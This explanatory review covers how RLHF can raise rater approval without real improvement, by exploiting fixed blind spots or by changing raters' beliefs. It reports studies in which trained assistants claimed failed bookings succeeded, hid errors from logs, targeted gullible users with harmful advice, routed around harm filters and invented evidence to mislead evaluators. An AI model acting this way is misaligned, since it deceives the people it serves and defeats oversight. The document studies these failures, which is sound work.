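# Measuring whether a trained model changed its raters' beliefs or exploited their fixed blind spots

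## Two ways a model can win approval it has not earned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people judge favourably. Developers use it for tasks where people can recognise a good result but nobody can write down a formula for one. The people who judge the outputs are called raters, and they may be paid annotators or ordinary users. Approval is any favourable judgment a rater gives, such as a thumbs-up, a vote, a high score or a verdict of "correct".

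A model trained on approval can win more of it without improving. It may make more errors of a kind that raters already overlook, or it may change what the raters believe, want or accept. Approval rises in both cases, so a developer who looks only at approval can't distinguish them. The remedies differ because extra time or better tools can help a rater catch an overlooked error, but a rater who has come to hold a false belief may spend the extra time confirming it. Evaluators therefore need to determine whether approval rose because the outputs changed or because the raters did.

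### From judgments to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments, typically by showing raters two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better, and use these to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model keeps the answers from turning into nonsense.

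The usual reward model rests on a simple assumption about raters, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then the probability that a rater prefers y to a rival answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The function r takes only the prompt and the answer as inputs, so it has no information about who was judging, what that person believed at the time, or whether the answer is true. Lambert points out that the preferred answer need only be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

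*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: whether an output is correct, whether a person working under a time limit rates it correct, and what score it gets in training. Training directly optimizes the score. Human ratings improve with the score to the extent that the reward model imitates people well, and correctness improves only to the extent that people can recognize it. Measuring how far approval departs from correctness requires a gold label, a verdict on the output that does not depend on the raters, such as one from software tests or from experts without a time limit. The gold gap is the rate at which raters approve outputs minus the rate at which the gold label marks them correct.

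This section is about RLHF failures that people miss even when they look at the output. Some other failures would be obvious to a rater. Lambert describes over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. One cause is a quirk of the reward model, such as a high score for repeating rare words, which leads to output that any person would reject.

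On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model was markedly sycophantic, flattering and validating users when accuracy or good sense called for something else. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Internal evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. In its early assessment, the company attributed the problem to several changes in combination, so the effect of the clicks alone is unknown. It is also unclear whether users already liked being agreed with or the model led them to like it.

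### The two failures

A blind spot is an error that a rater makes in judging some kind of output and would have made before seeing the trained model's outputs. Suppose a rater has a few minutes to judge an answer about a long magazine article, and the answer supports its conclusion with a quotation that isn't in the article. She marks the answer correct because she doesn't check quotations when she is in a hurry, and she didn't check them before she saw this model's outputs either. When training shifts a model towards outputs that fall into blind spots, approval rises without any change in the rater.

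A man might spend an evening talking to a chatbot about his cold and come away convinced that antibiotics cure colds. When rating answers to medical questions the following week, he would mark down one that explains that antibiotics do nothing against a cold virus and mark up one that recommends asking for a prescription. A month earlier he would have done the reverse. A rater's state is the set of beliefs, preferences and standards that the rater brings to a judgment, and rater change is a change in that state caused by exposure to a model's outputs.

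Two theoretical papers from 2024, with overlapping authors, model these failures under opposite assumptions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) assumes a "stateless" human whose values stay fixed but who sees only part of what happened. In its example, an AI assistant installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. The human reads a clean log and has to guess what it means. If she thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, RLHF favours hiding the errors. The paper calls this deceptive inflation, which it defines as behaviour that, compared with some reference behaviour, increases both the average amount by which the human overestimates the results and how good the results look to her overall.

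*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models the human as having a "cognitive state" that the AI can alter. This state includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an outcome, so the same person can later score the same outcome differently. In the paper's example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores every later showing at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total returns to zero at the second showing and is positive from the third.

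Carroll and colleagues argue that developers cannot fully solve the problem by learning the reward model once, from people who have not interacted with the trained model, and then freezing it. A frozen reward model can entrench whatever the person wanted at the start, and the outcomes that score highest by those old preferences may require changing the person. Developers also do not always freeze the reward model. Lambert describes preference data arriving in weekly batches, ideally on outputs from the current family of models, so annotators can see outputs from successive versions of the model they are helping to train. He lists whether repeated labelling shifts their preferences as an open question.

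Both failures can occur in one system. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) lists malleable beliefs and preferences, along with partial observation, as weaknesses that training on feedback can exploit. A useful measure therefore has to show how much of the approval comes from each.

### Splitting the rise in approval

Let A(model, rater state) be the share of a model's outputs that raters in a given state approve. Training replaces the old model with the trained one, and exposure may replace the raters' old state with a new one. The total rise in approval is A(trained, new state) − A(old, old state). Adding and subtracting A(trained, old state) splits it:

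Output part = A(trained, old state) − A(old, old state)

Rater part = A(trained, new state) − A(trained, old state)

The output part compares different outputs judged by the same raters, while the rater part compares different raters judging the same outputs. Fresh raters, who have not seen the trained model's outputs before, represent the old state, and exposed raters, who have seen them, represent the new one.

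Suppose the old model and the trained model are both right 50% of the time. Fresh raters approve 50% of the old model's outputs and 60% of the trained model's. Raters previously exposed to the trained model approve 66% of its outputs. The output part is 60 − 50 = 10 points, and the rater part is 66 − 60 = 6 points. Since the trained model is no more accurate than the old one, there is no real improvement to subtract, so the 10 points come from blind spots and the 6 from rater change. The gold gap is 0 for the old model, 10 points for the trained model with fresh raters, and 16 points with exposed raters.

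If the trained model had been right 54% of the time, it would have earned some of those ten points. The simple correction subtracts the four-point gain in correctness from the output part, leaving six points for blind spots. This is rough because raters sometimes reject right answers and approve wrong ones. Suppose that fresh raters approve 70% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, so that a model that is right half the time again gets 50% approval. A four-point gain in correctness then raises approval by only 1.6 points, and subtracting all four gives the model credit for improvement that the raters did not notice.

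In the same invented example, with correctness fixed, approval rises from 50% to 60% if raters accept 50% of the wrong outputs instead of 30%. It rises by the same amount if they instead accept 90% of the right outputs rather than 70%, perhaps because the trained model explains itself more clearly. Only the extra approval of wrong outputs points to a blind spot. The example assumes that the whole rise came from wrong outputs, but a real study has to check whether the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters judge to be right, went up. The rater part needs the same check, since a model can also teach raters true things that help them recognise more right answers.

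The remaining combination is exposed raters judging the old model. Suppose they approve 52% of its outputs. Exposure then raises approval by two points on the old model's outputs and six on the trained model's, so four of the six points appear only when exposed raters judge the trained model. This could happen if the raters' new belief concerned a topic that the trained model keeps bringing up. The formula assigns those four points to the rater. Other assignments are possible, but this one is defensible because the points disappear when fresh raters take over.

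Statisticians call the output part a natural direct effect. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) defines this as the effect a cause would have if an intermediate variable kept the value it would have had without the cause. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches as a side effect, and its manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work if the headaches were eliminated. Here, training corresponds to the drug, and the change in the rater corresponds to the headaches.

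Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the same idea into a training target. They label some parts of the world "delicate", such as a person's political beliefs, and propose rewarding an agent only for effects that do not pass through them. They also warn that experiments cannot identify such effects beyond a single time step. This limit matters for long conversations. For one answer and one judgment, a fresh rater supplies the missing quantity, A(trained, old state). But by the twentieth turn of a conversation, the user has already been exposed to the model's earlier answers, and a new rater who reads the transcript before judging the last answer gets much the same exposure.

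### False beliefs that stay with the item and false beliefs that travel

One objection to using belief to distinguish the two failures is that every fooled rater may believe something false about the answer in front of her, so the presence of a false belief would not tell them apart. The rater who accepts the fabricated quotation falsely believes that the article contains it, and the human with the clean log may believe that the installation went well. Lang and colleagues also tie their definition to a philosophical account of deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs.

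The two cases differ in whether the belief affects other judgments. An item-level belief concerns only the output being judged and has no further effect once the rater moves on, while a carried-over belief affects verdicts on other items or at later times. The woman would judge a new answer about a new article as she would have before, but the man with the cold may judge an answer to a new medical question differently.

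The two can overlap. If the woman's next question is about the same article, the invented sentence may affect that verdict too, in which case a single output has both exploited a blind spot and changed her beliefs. A rater may also learn no false facts but come to trust the model, and stop checking after forty confident answers. This counts as rater change because her standards have moved, but it also creates new gaps in her checking that later wrong answers can get through. Questions about facts would miss this change, while a comparison with fresh raters would detect it.

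There is experimental evidence that changing raters' beliefs can change their approval of the same material. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers' beliefs about the ability of the agent they are judging. In its example, a car can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road well away from it. A labeller who expects flawless driving has reason to prefer the cliff road, while one who expects mistakes has reason to prefer the detour. In a human study, priming participants changed their beliefs about the agent's ability, and their preferences shifted by a statistically significant amount. However, the experimenters did the priming, not a trained model trying to win approval. The result makes a nonzero rater part plausible but doesn't establish whether RLHF produces one.

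### Four measurements

Researchers can measure the gold gap, ask raters what they believe before and after exposure, and give the same outputs to fresh and exposed raters. They can also use anchor items, which are unchanged items that raters judge at two or more times.

| Measurement | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Gold gap | Raters approve more outputs than are right | Whether the raters have changed |
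| Belief before and after | A stated belief moved | Whether the new belief altered any rating |
| Fresh against exposed raters | Exposure changes approval of the same outputs | Which belief, preference or standard changed |
| Anchor items | Ratings moved although the item did not | Whether the model, something else or chance moved them |

Ordinary training data seldom allow a comparison of fresh raters with exposed ones. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) notes that preference datasets usually lack any record of what a rater saw earlier. The paper is about stress and attention during annotation, and it offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but no findings. One of its arguments also applies to beliefs. If raters' states vary independently around a stable centre, averaging over many labels removes most of the variation, but it does not remove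 a persistent shift in one direction. A popular chatbot that teaches many raters the same falsehood would produce such a shift.

Anchor items call for caution because ratings are already unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM, a collection of human ratings of chatbot answers, received ratings across the entire scale. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped the preferences that people had just stated, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. A rise from 4 to 5 on one anchor item is therefore weak evidence of a change in raters' beliefs. The shift has to appear across many items and exceed the drift among raters who were not exposed to the model.

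Ratings may shift reliably even when raters' beliefs stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed the preferences people expressed by training them to compare options in a particular way, and in some settings just by rewording the question. They designed these interventions not to change people's underlying goals. Their participants judged the routes of a simulated vehicle, not text, but a rater could similarly learn from a chatbot's answers what a "helpful" answer is supposed to look like. Her ratings would then shift without any change in her beliefs about the world, and a researcher who had only the ratings could easily mistake this for a change of belief.

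## Simulated users whose rules are known

When ratings rise, a researcher usually has to infer why, because nobody can look up the rules a person judges by. Simulated users remove most of that difficulty, because the researcher decides in advance what each user likes, what each user can see and how events in the conversation affect later ratings. In 2024 Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to please such users. When the model won approval it had not earned, they could trace that approval to the rule that produced it.

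### The training loop

Language models played the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, such as a message from an IT manager who keeps failing to quit smoking. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then took the user's point of view and rated the assistant's replies. In one environment GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did this job because Llama's ratings were not realistic enough. Each round of training went as follows:

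1. The current assistant holds one conversation from each of a batch of new opening situations, usually 160 per environment.
2. The rating model scores each reply from 1 to 10. In conversations with more than one reply, the scores are averaged.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. With 160 conversations, that makes ten of each. The rest play no part in training.
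4. Training makes the replies in the thumbs-up group more likely and those in the thumbs-down group less likely.
5. The updated assistant begins the next round, and the loop continues until ratings stop rising.

The fourth step uses Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad. An ordinary reward model needs ratings of two answers to the same prompt, and people who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down seldom provide both. The assistant gets no explanation of why a reply scored well. Its replies vary by chance, and training reinforces the ones that users liked. Llama had already been through safety training and was almost harmless at the start, apart from some cases in one environment, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

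No opening situation was repeated, so every conversation began with a new user who had no memory of earlier conversations. Any change in a rater therefore had to happen within a single conversation, which contained only one or two assistant replies. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. Their experiment provides little evidence about changes that build up over weeks of use.

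### Four environments

| Environment | What the simulated user rewards | What the assistant learned | Source of the extra approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking-assistance | Hearing of no errors | To claim success, avoid the subject or discourage the booking | A blind spot, and possibly a changed wish |
| Political-questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | A taste the user already had |
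| Therapy-talk | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit | A taste the user already had |
| Action-advice | Replies that suit the user's mood | To steer an undecided user towards a risky action | A change in the user during the conversation |

In booking-assistance, the assistant tries to book a flight, a hotel, a restaurant table or an event, and the booking tool returns an error. The user sees the assistant's messages but not the error. Since these users dislike errors, the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through, or sometimes to ignore the failure and ask for more details. The user would have missed the error before training too, so this is a blind spot. The assistant did not have to discover it, because its instructions stated that the user would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. The instructions also forbade it to give ticket details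 that had not come from a successful tool call, but training overrode that rule.

Nothing comparable is hidden in political-questions or therapy-talk. For one type of therapy user, the rating model's instructions said that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". Such a user can read an encouraging reply in full and still rate it highly. In the split between an output part and a rater part, this approval belongs to the output part, because the user's taste existed before training and did not change. But more time or a view of the tool's log would not change the user's verdict. To call the approval undeserved, an evaluator needs an outside standard, such as the advice's effect on the user's finances.

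The users in action-advice are unsure whether to do something risky, such as gambling online or skipping their medication. After the assistant's first reply, another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation draws the decision at random with that probability. A user who goes ahead comes back and reports a good experience, and the good mood can raise the ratings of later replies. Some of the later approval therefore depends on what has happened to the user, and the same closing message might well score lower with someone who had decided against gambling. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users took the risky action far more often. This is the closest of the four environments to rater change, although the experiment recorded changes in behaviour and mood and did not measure beliefs.

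One of the replies in booking-assistance is harder to classify. After a failed booking, the assistant might ask, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This hides the error and may also make the user less keen to travel. A researcher could tell the two effects apart by revealing the error afterwards. A user who still wanted the ticket would presumably withdraw the approval, while one who no longer wanted to travel might not mind. Williams and colleagues measured how often the assistant tried to discourage users, but not how often it changed their minds. For action-advice, they did measure the corresponding effect by counting the users who took the risky action.

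They considered the same distinction when naming what they found. Earlier work had used "feedback tampering" for manipulating users into giving better feedback. They chose "feedback gaming" instead because they thought the earlier term implied deeper and more lasting changes, for example to a person's values, though they add that the mathematics would permit either description.

### Finding the 2% who can be exploited

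Few people who ask a therapy chatbot about their gambling would rate it highly for telling them to continue, so the researchers ran therapy-talk again with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that supported the harmful habit, while the others preferred replies that told them to stop. The assistant also received notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

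When only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant still learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, two with gameable users. The typical reply to a gameable user could be harmful, but even if those users approved of every harmful reply, the harm would add at most two percentage points to the gold gap across all conversations.

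The assistant could target gameable users without being told they were gullible. Half the users in the follow-up experiments were gameable, and in one experiment the only clue was the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The assistant learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use descriptions of character. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful at first. The result also shows that an assistant can target users without understanding vulnerability, since it can use any detail that correlates with higher ratings.

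In another variant, the opening situations gave no clue to the kind of user, so the assistant had to infer it from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. It misread some users with sound judgment and so gave them harmful advice.

Paid annotators are harder to target in this way, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. It can exploit weaknesses that many annotators share, but not those peculiar to one person. A chatbot that remembers its users has much more information about the person it is answering.

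### Filters and tests that missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with limited success. They mixed standard safety-training examples into each round, which did little even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving this filter a simple instruction, a long list of principles or a five-point scale of harm, and in another version they used the rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

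In booking-assistance, the filter stopped the assistant from learning to lie about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often let these replies through, even though it had access to the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. It had closed off the blind spot but left the incentive in place, and the assistant shifted to changing what users wanted. A developer who counted only false confirmations would have concluded that the filter worked.

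In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter identified most of the harmful conversations. The assistant still became harmful, apparently because it learned from borderline conversations that passed the filter. If mildly encouraging replies consistently outscore cautious ones, training can make the assistant more encouraging than any reply that passed the filter.

The researchers then gave the trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test consists of quiz questions with added remarks such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In the other, a user requests comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution and mentions liking it or having written it. The scores often barely changed, and when only 2% of users had been gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

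Part of the explanation is that the test questions lack the details that trigger the behaviour. An assistant that encourages gambling only when its notes describe a dependent user will look normal in a quiz. This cannot be the whole explanation, because scores often stayed flat even when every user in training had been gameable. The harmful behaviour also spread beyond situations like those in training. For example, the assistant trained on action-advice also lied about bookings. The tests were evidently measuring something else, since a model can resist a wrong quiz answer and still tell someone to keep gambling. Safety training widened this mismatch, because it improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy-talk.

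A language model that judged conversations from the training environments did better, at least where the harm was obvious, but it often missed the subtler nudges in booking-assistance and action-advice. Outside evaluators would also struggle to repeat the check because they do not normally have a developer's training conversations.

### A rater who sees only part of what happened

Booking-assistance is close to a case that Lang and colleagues analyse mathematically. They write s for everything that happened, called the trajectory, o for what the rater observes, such as a log, and G(s) for the trajectory's true value to her. After seeing the log she considers every trajectory that could have produced it and gives each a probability, B(s | o). The trajectory then looks to her as good as the average of those possibilities:

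G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) · G(s′), where o is the log that s produces and the sum runs over all possible trajectories s′.

The overestimation error is the amount by which this exceeds the truth, or zero if it does not:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)).

Ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it trains the assistant to maximise the average of G_obs instead of G. An assistant shows deceptive inflation if its averages of E⁺ and G_obs are both higher than those of a reference assistant, here the one that best satisfies the rater's true values.

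In the paper's installation example, an assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card and may now try to install CUDA, a software package for running programs on it. The attempt succeeds half the time. If it fails, the assistant can leave the error in the log or suppress it. When the log does not mention CUDA, the rater thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure and that it never tried. With a one-point penalty for hiding an error, the values are these:

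| What happened | What the log shows about CUDA | True value | Value as it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | Success | 11 | 11 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error | −4 | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −5 | −2 |
| No attempt | Nothing | 1 | −2 |

The −2 in the last two rows is the average of −5 and 1. An assistant that shows its errors has a true average value of ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5, and its apparent value is the same. An assistant that hides its errors has a true average value of ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3, but its apparent value is ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5. Hiding errors raises the average overestimation error from 0 to 1.5 and the apparent value from 3.5 to 4.5, so both conditions hold. RLHF would select the assistant that hides its errors, although the rater would be better off with the other one.

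If the rater were suspicious enough, hiding an error would become the worse choice. A rater who assigns probability q to a hidden failure values a log without CUDA at 1 − 6q. Hiding an error is the better choice when this value is above −4, which means when q is below 5/6.

But a rater's suspicion can also make RLHF prefer the wrong behavior. Suppose that the installation succeeds only 10% of the time and that q is 90%. The best course is not to try, which is worth 1, but the resulting log looks worth only −4.4 to the rater. Trying openly is worth −2.5 and looks worth the same, so RLHF prefers it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, meaning that the assistant corrects the rater's underestimate at the expense of what she really wants. They prove that an assistant that is optimal under RLHF but not by the rater's true values must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both,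 provided that each situation always produces the same observation and that the truly best assistant is not itself optimal under RLHF.

The blind spot comes from missing information combined with a wrong guess about how the assistant behaves. If the rater reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the assistant behaved, the apparent and true averages would agree even though her view is limited. In the first example, she would know that the assistant always attempts the installation and hides its errors, so a log that doesn't mention CUDA must follow a failed installation. She would value that log at −5.

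The definition does not require the assistant to intend any of this. In Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the paper's authors, says the team deliberately left the assistant's internal reasoning out of the definition. An assistant that learns by trial and error to gain approval by giving people false beliefs therefore meets it. This avoids a problem Williams and colleagues had when they asked their trained assistant to write out its reasoning before replying. The assistant nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and they could not tell whether the written reasoning reflected how it had arrived at the advice.

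Because the rater is stateless, the formalism covers blind spots but not rater change. She gives the same log the same score however many logs she has already seen, so the rater part is zero by assumption. If months of tidy logs instead reduced her suspicion from 90% to 50%, her score for a log that doesn't mention CUDA would rise from −4.4 to −2, although neither the log nor the installation had changed. That increase would be rater change, and it would also make hiding errors worthwhile when it had not been before.

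Lang and colleagues also exclude cases in which an AI system directly reports the outcome of its own actions. Their model therefore fits an assistant that doesn't mention a failed booking better than one that reports a booking succeeded.

### From simulated users to real ones

Experiments with simulated users can show what training will find when a weakness exists, but not how common the weakness is among people. The researchers chose the 2% figure themselves, and they made the booking tool fail every time and the risky actions turn out pleasantly. They acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic and present the results as evidence that manipulation can emerge. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real users reward harmful replies and that some clue lets a model recognise them. Studies of people are needed to find out whether such a minority exists and how large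 it is. Wen and colleagues, for instance, had people judge a trained model's answers against gold labels.

In a later simulation, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed benign users with biased ones, generated 20,000 conversations and trained assistants on the resulting feedback. Assistants became significantly less honest even when only 10% of the users were biased. The main tests check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when a situation gives it a reason to, which may be why they detected a change that the sycophancy tests had not. The two studies also differ in their training data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

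*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites the study by Hu and colleagues, along with those of Williams and Wen, as evidence that feedback, flawed training examples and biased users can make models manipulative or dishonest. But the researchers invented the biased users, so the study adds evidence about training and not about people.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would receive a heart emoji from real users. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, a little weight or more weight, and randomly assigned each user to one version. Hearts became 9.7% more frequent with the lower weight and 28% more frequent with the higher one. About one message in a thousand receives a heart,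 so a 28% rise means roughly 13 hearts per 10,000 messages instead of 10.

The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell more at the higher weight. Too much training on hearts also led to repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People already tended to use hearts to end a conversation warmly, so the farewells probably exploited an existing habit.

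The reward model's predictions are a further hint that users' tastes were fairly stable. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, they had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in live reactions. If exposure to particular versions had greatly changed what people liked, predictions based on past reactions should have done worse. But a general warming towards the chatbot would have left the correlation intact, and none of those versions had been trained directly to get hearts.

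The live test cannot settle the question either, because users stayed with their assigned version. The 28% therefore combines their response to different replies with any effect of having talked to that version before. To separate the two, Meta would have had to show the most heart-seeking version's replies to people who had been using the ordinary one.

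## Answers judged against a gold label: the QuALITY and APPS experiments

Wen and colleagues (ICLR 2025) took their gold labels from two tasks that come with answer keys. For each task, they trained a small language model with RLHF, then had people judge its outputs from before and after training. People approved more of the later outputs, although the models had become barely more accurate.

### The tasks and the three rewards

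QuALITY is a collection of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words). Each question normally has four possible answers. Wen and colleagues kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose between them and write an argument for its choice. APPS is a collection of programming problems, which the model had to solve by writing Python programs.

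Correctness, human ratings and the training score, or the true, human and training rewards, took these forms in the two tasks:

| Reward | QuALITY | APPS |
|---|---|---|
| True | The answer matches the one that three to five readers chose without a time limit | The program passes every test for the problem, 34 on average |
| Human | An evaluator agrees with the answer within 3 minutes | An evaluator judges the program correct within 10 minutes |
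| Training | A reward model's score | The program passes the two easiest tests |

The QuALITY model had two versions. One was trained with a task-specific reward model, which had learned from people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments. The other was trained with a general reward model, which had learned from data collected by Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

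For APPS, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they first watched how evaluators checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests in the answer key, meaning the two that the untrained model's programs passed most often. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for the true reward and 0.63 between two evaluators.

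The researchers hired 45 freelancers through Upwork to judge the QuALITY answers. After a trial round they kept 35, dropping people whose accuracy was too low, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For APPS they hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students, and kept ten. The evaluators they kept were probably harder to fool than the others.

Evaluators on QuALITY could read the passage, and those on APPS could run the program on their own tests. They rated their confidence that the output was right at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. They earned more for correct verdicts.

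Each task used 250 questions. Both models were right on 100 of them, both were wrong on another 100, and only one was right on the remaining 50. The researchers reweighted the verdicts so the overall figures reflected the natural mix of questions.

### Where the extra approval came from

| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
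| QuALITY, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first set-up, evaluators gave the wrong verdict more than half the time after the model had been through RLHF, which is worse than chance.

The published figures are enough to work out how much of the extra approval went to wrong outputs. Let c be the share of outputs that are right, R the share that are right and approved, and W the share that are wrong and approved. Then

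Approval = R + W

Error rate = W + (c − R)

Approval and error rate add up to 2W + c. If c stays the same, W therefore rises by half the sum of their rises. For APPS this is (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points, so wrong programs account for the whole rise in approval. For QuALITY with the general reward model, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points by which approval rose.

With the task-specific reward model it is 10.8 points, more than the entire rise of 6.0, so evaluators must have accepted more wrong answers and fewer right ones. These figures are approximate because correctness changed slightly, but each point of change in correctness moves the result by only half a point.

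The false positive rates come only from questions that both models got wrong. Without this restriction, the two rates would cover different sets of questions. If training had taught the model to answer the easy questions but not the obscure ones, evaluators would miss a larger share of its errors because obscure questions are harder to check, even if its arguments were no more persuasive than before.

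Comparing only the cases where both models are wrong also isolates the effect of the argument on QuALITY. Each question has only two possible answers, so both models have chosen the same wrong one, and the evaluators' greater willingness to accept it must come from the argument. On APPS, two wrong programs can be wrong in different ways, so differences between the programs could also affect whether evaluators accept them.

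### Whether the outputs or the evaluators changed

Wen and colleagues compared the outputs of two models, so the difference they measured belongs to the output part of the split between an output part and a rater part. The same pool of evaluators judged both models without knowing which had produced an output. Each evaluator saw a question only once, so nobody could use what they had learned from one model's answer to judge the other's. The paper summarises one finding as "RLHF weakens humans' ability to evaluate", which, read literally, describes a change in the raters that the experiment did not measure.

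If reading the trained model's arguments had made evaluators careless in general, they would have been careless with the initial model's outputs too, and the false positive rates for both models would have risen. Comparing the two models cannot detect a rise they share. Wen and colleagues did not measure what the evaluators believed or how strict they were at the beginning and end of the work, so their study does not show whether the evaluators changed.

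The difference between the two models' results could also partly reflect a change in the evaluators. If evaluators came to trust quotations after reading many neat ones, and the trained model used more of them, that trust would have helped the trained model more than the initial one. Comparing the models on only each evaluator's first few verdicts would partly check for this, because those verdicts are the closest to a fresh evaluator's.

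Some evidence suggests that people's standards are fairly stable over a short task. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels suggested by an AI system. Those who encountered three errors at the start corrected slightly too much afterwards, but the effect was small and may have been spurious. Attitudes to AI mattered more, with annotators who had more negative attitudes correcting the suggestions more often. But each annotator checked only ten items, so the study is weak evidence about longer periods of work. Noticing three errors is also a different experience from missing them.

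Wen and colleagues tested two other explanations, one of which was that a few gullible evaluators had produced the whole effect. To check this, they compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models. The rate was higher on the trained model for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% for APPS. The average increase was statistically significant in all three set-ups, though only just for APPS (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators.

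The other possibility was that evaluators had put less effort into judging the trained model's outputs. On APPS, they spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The evidence from QuALITY is weaker because evaluators used the full three minutes for both models, so time spent can't show whether their effort differed.

### What the evaluators overlooked

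Both QuALITY models invented evidence. The initial model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and it could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. The trained model was more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more relevant. In one case it made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access journals, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which can mislead even an evaluator who looks them up.

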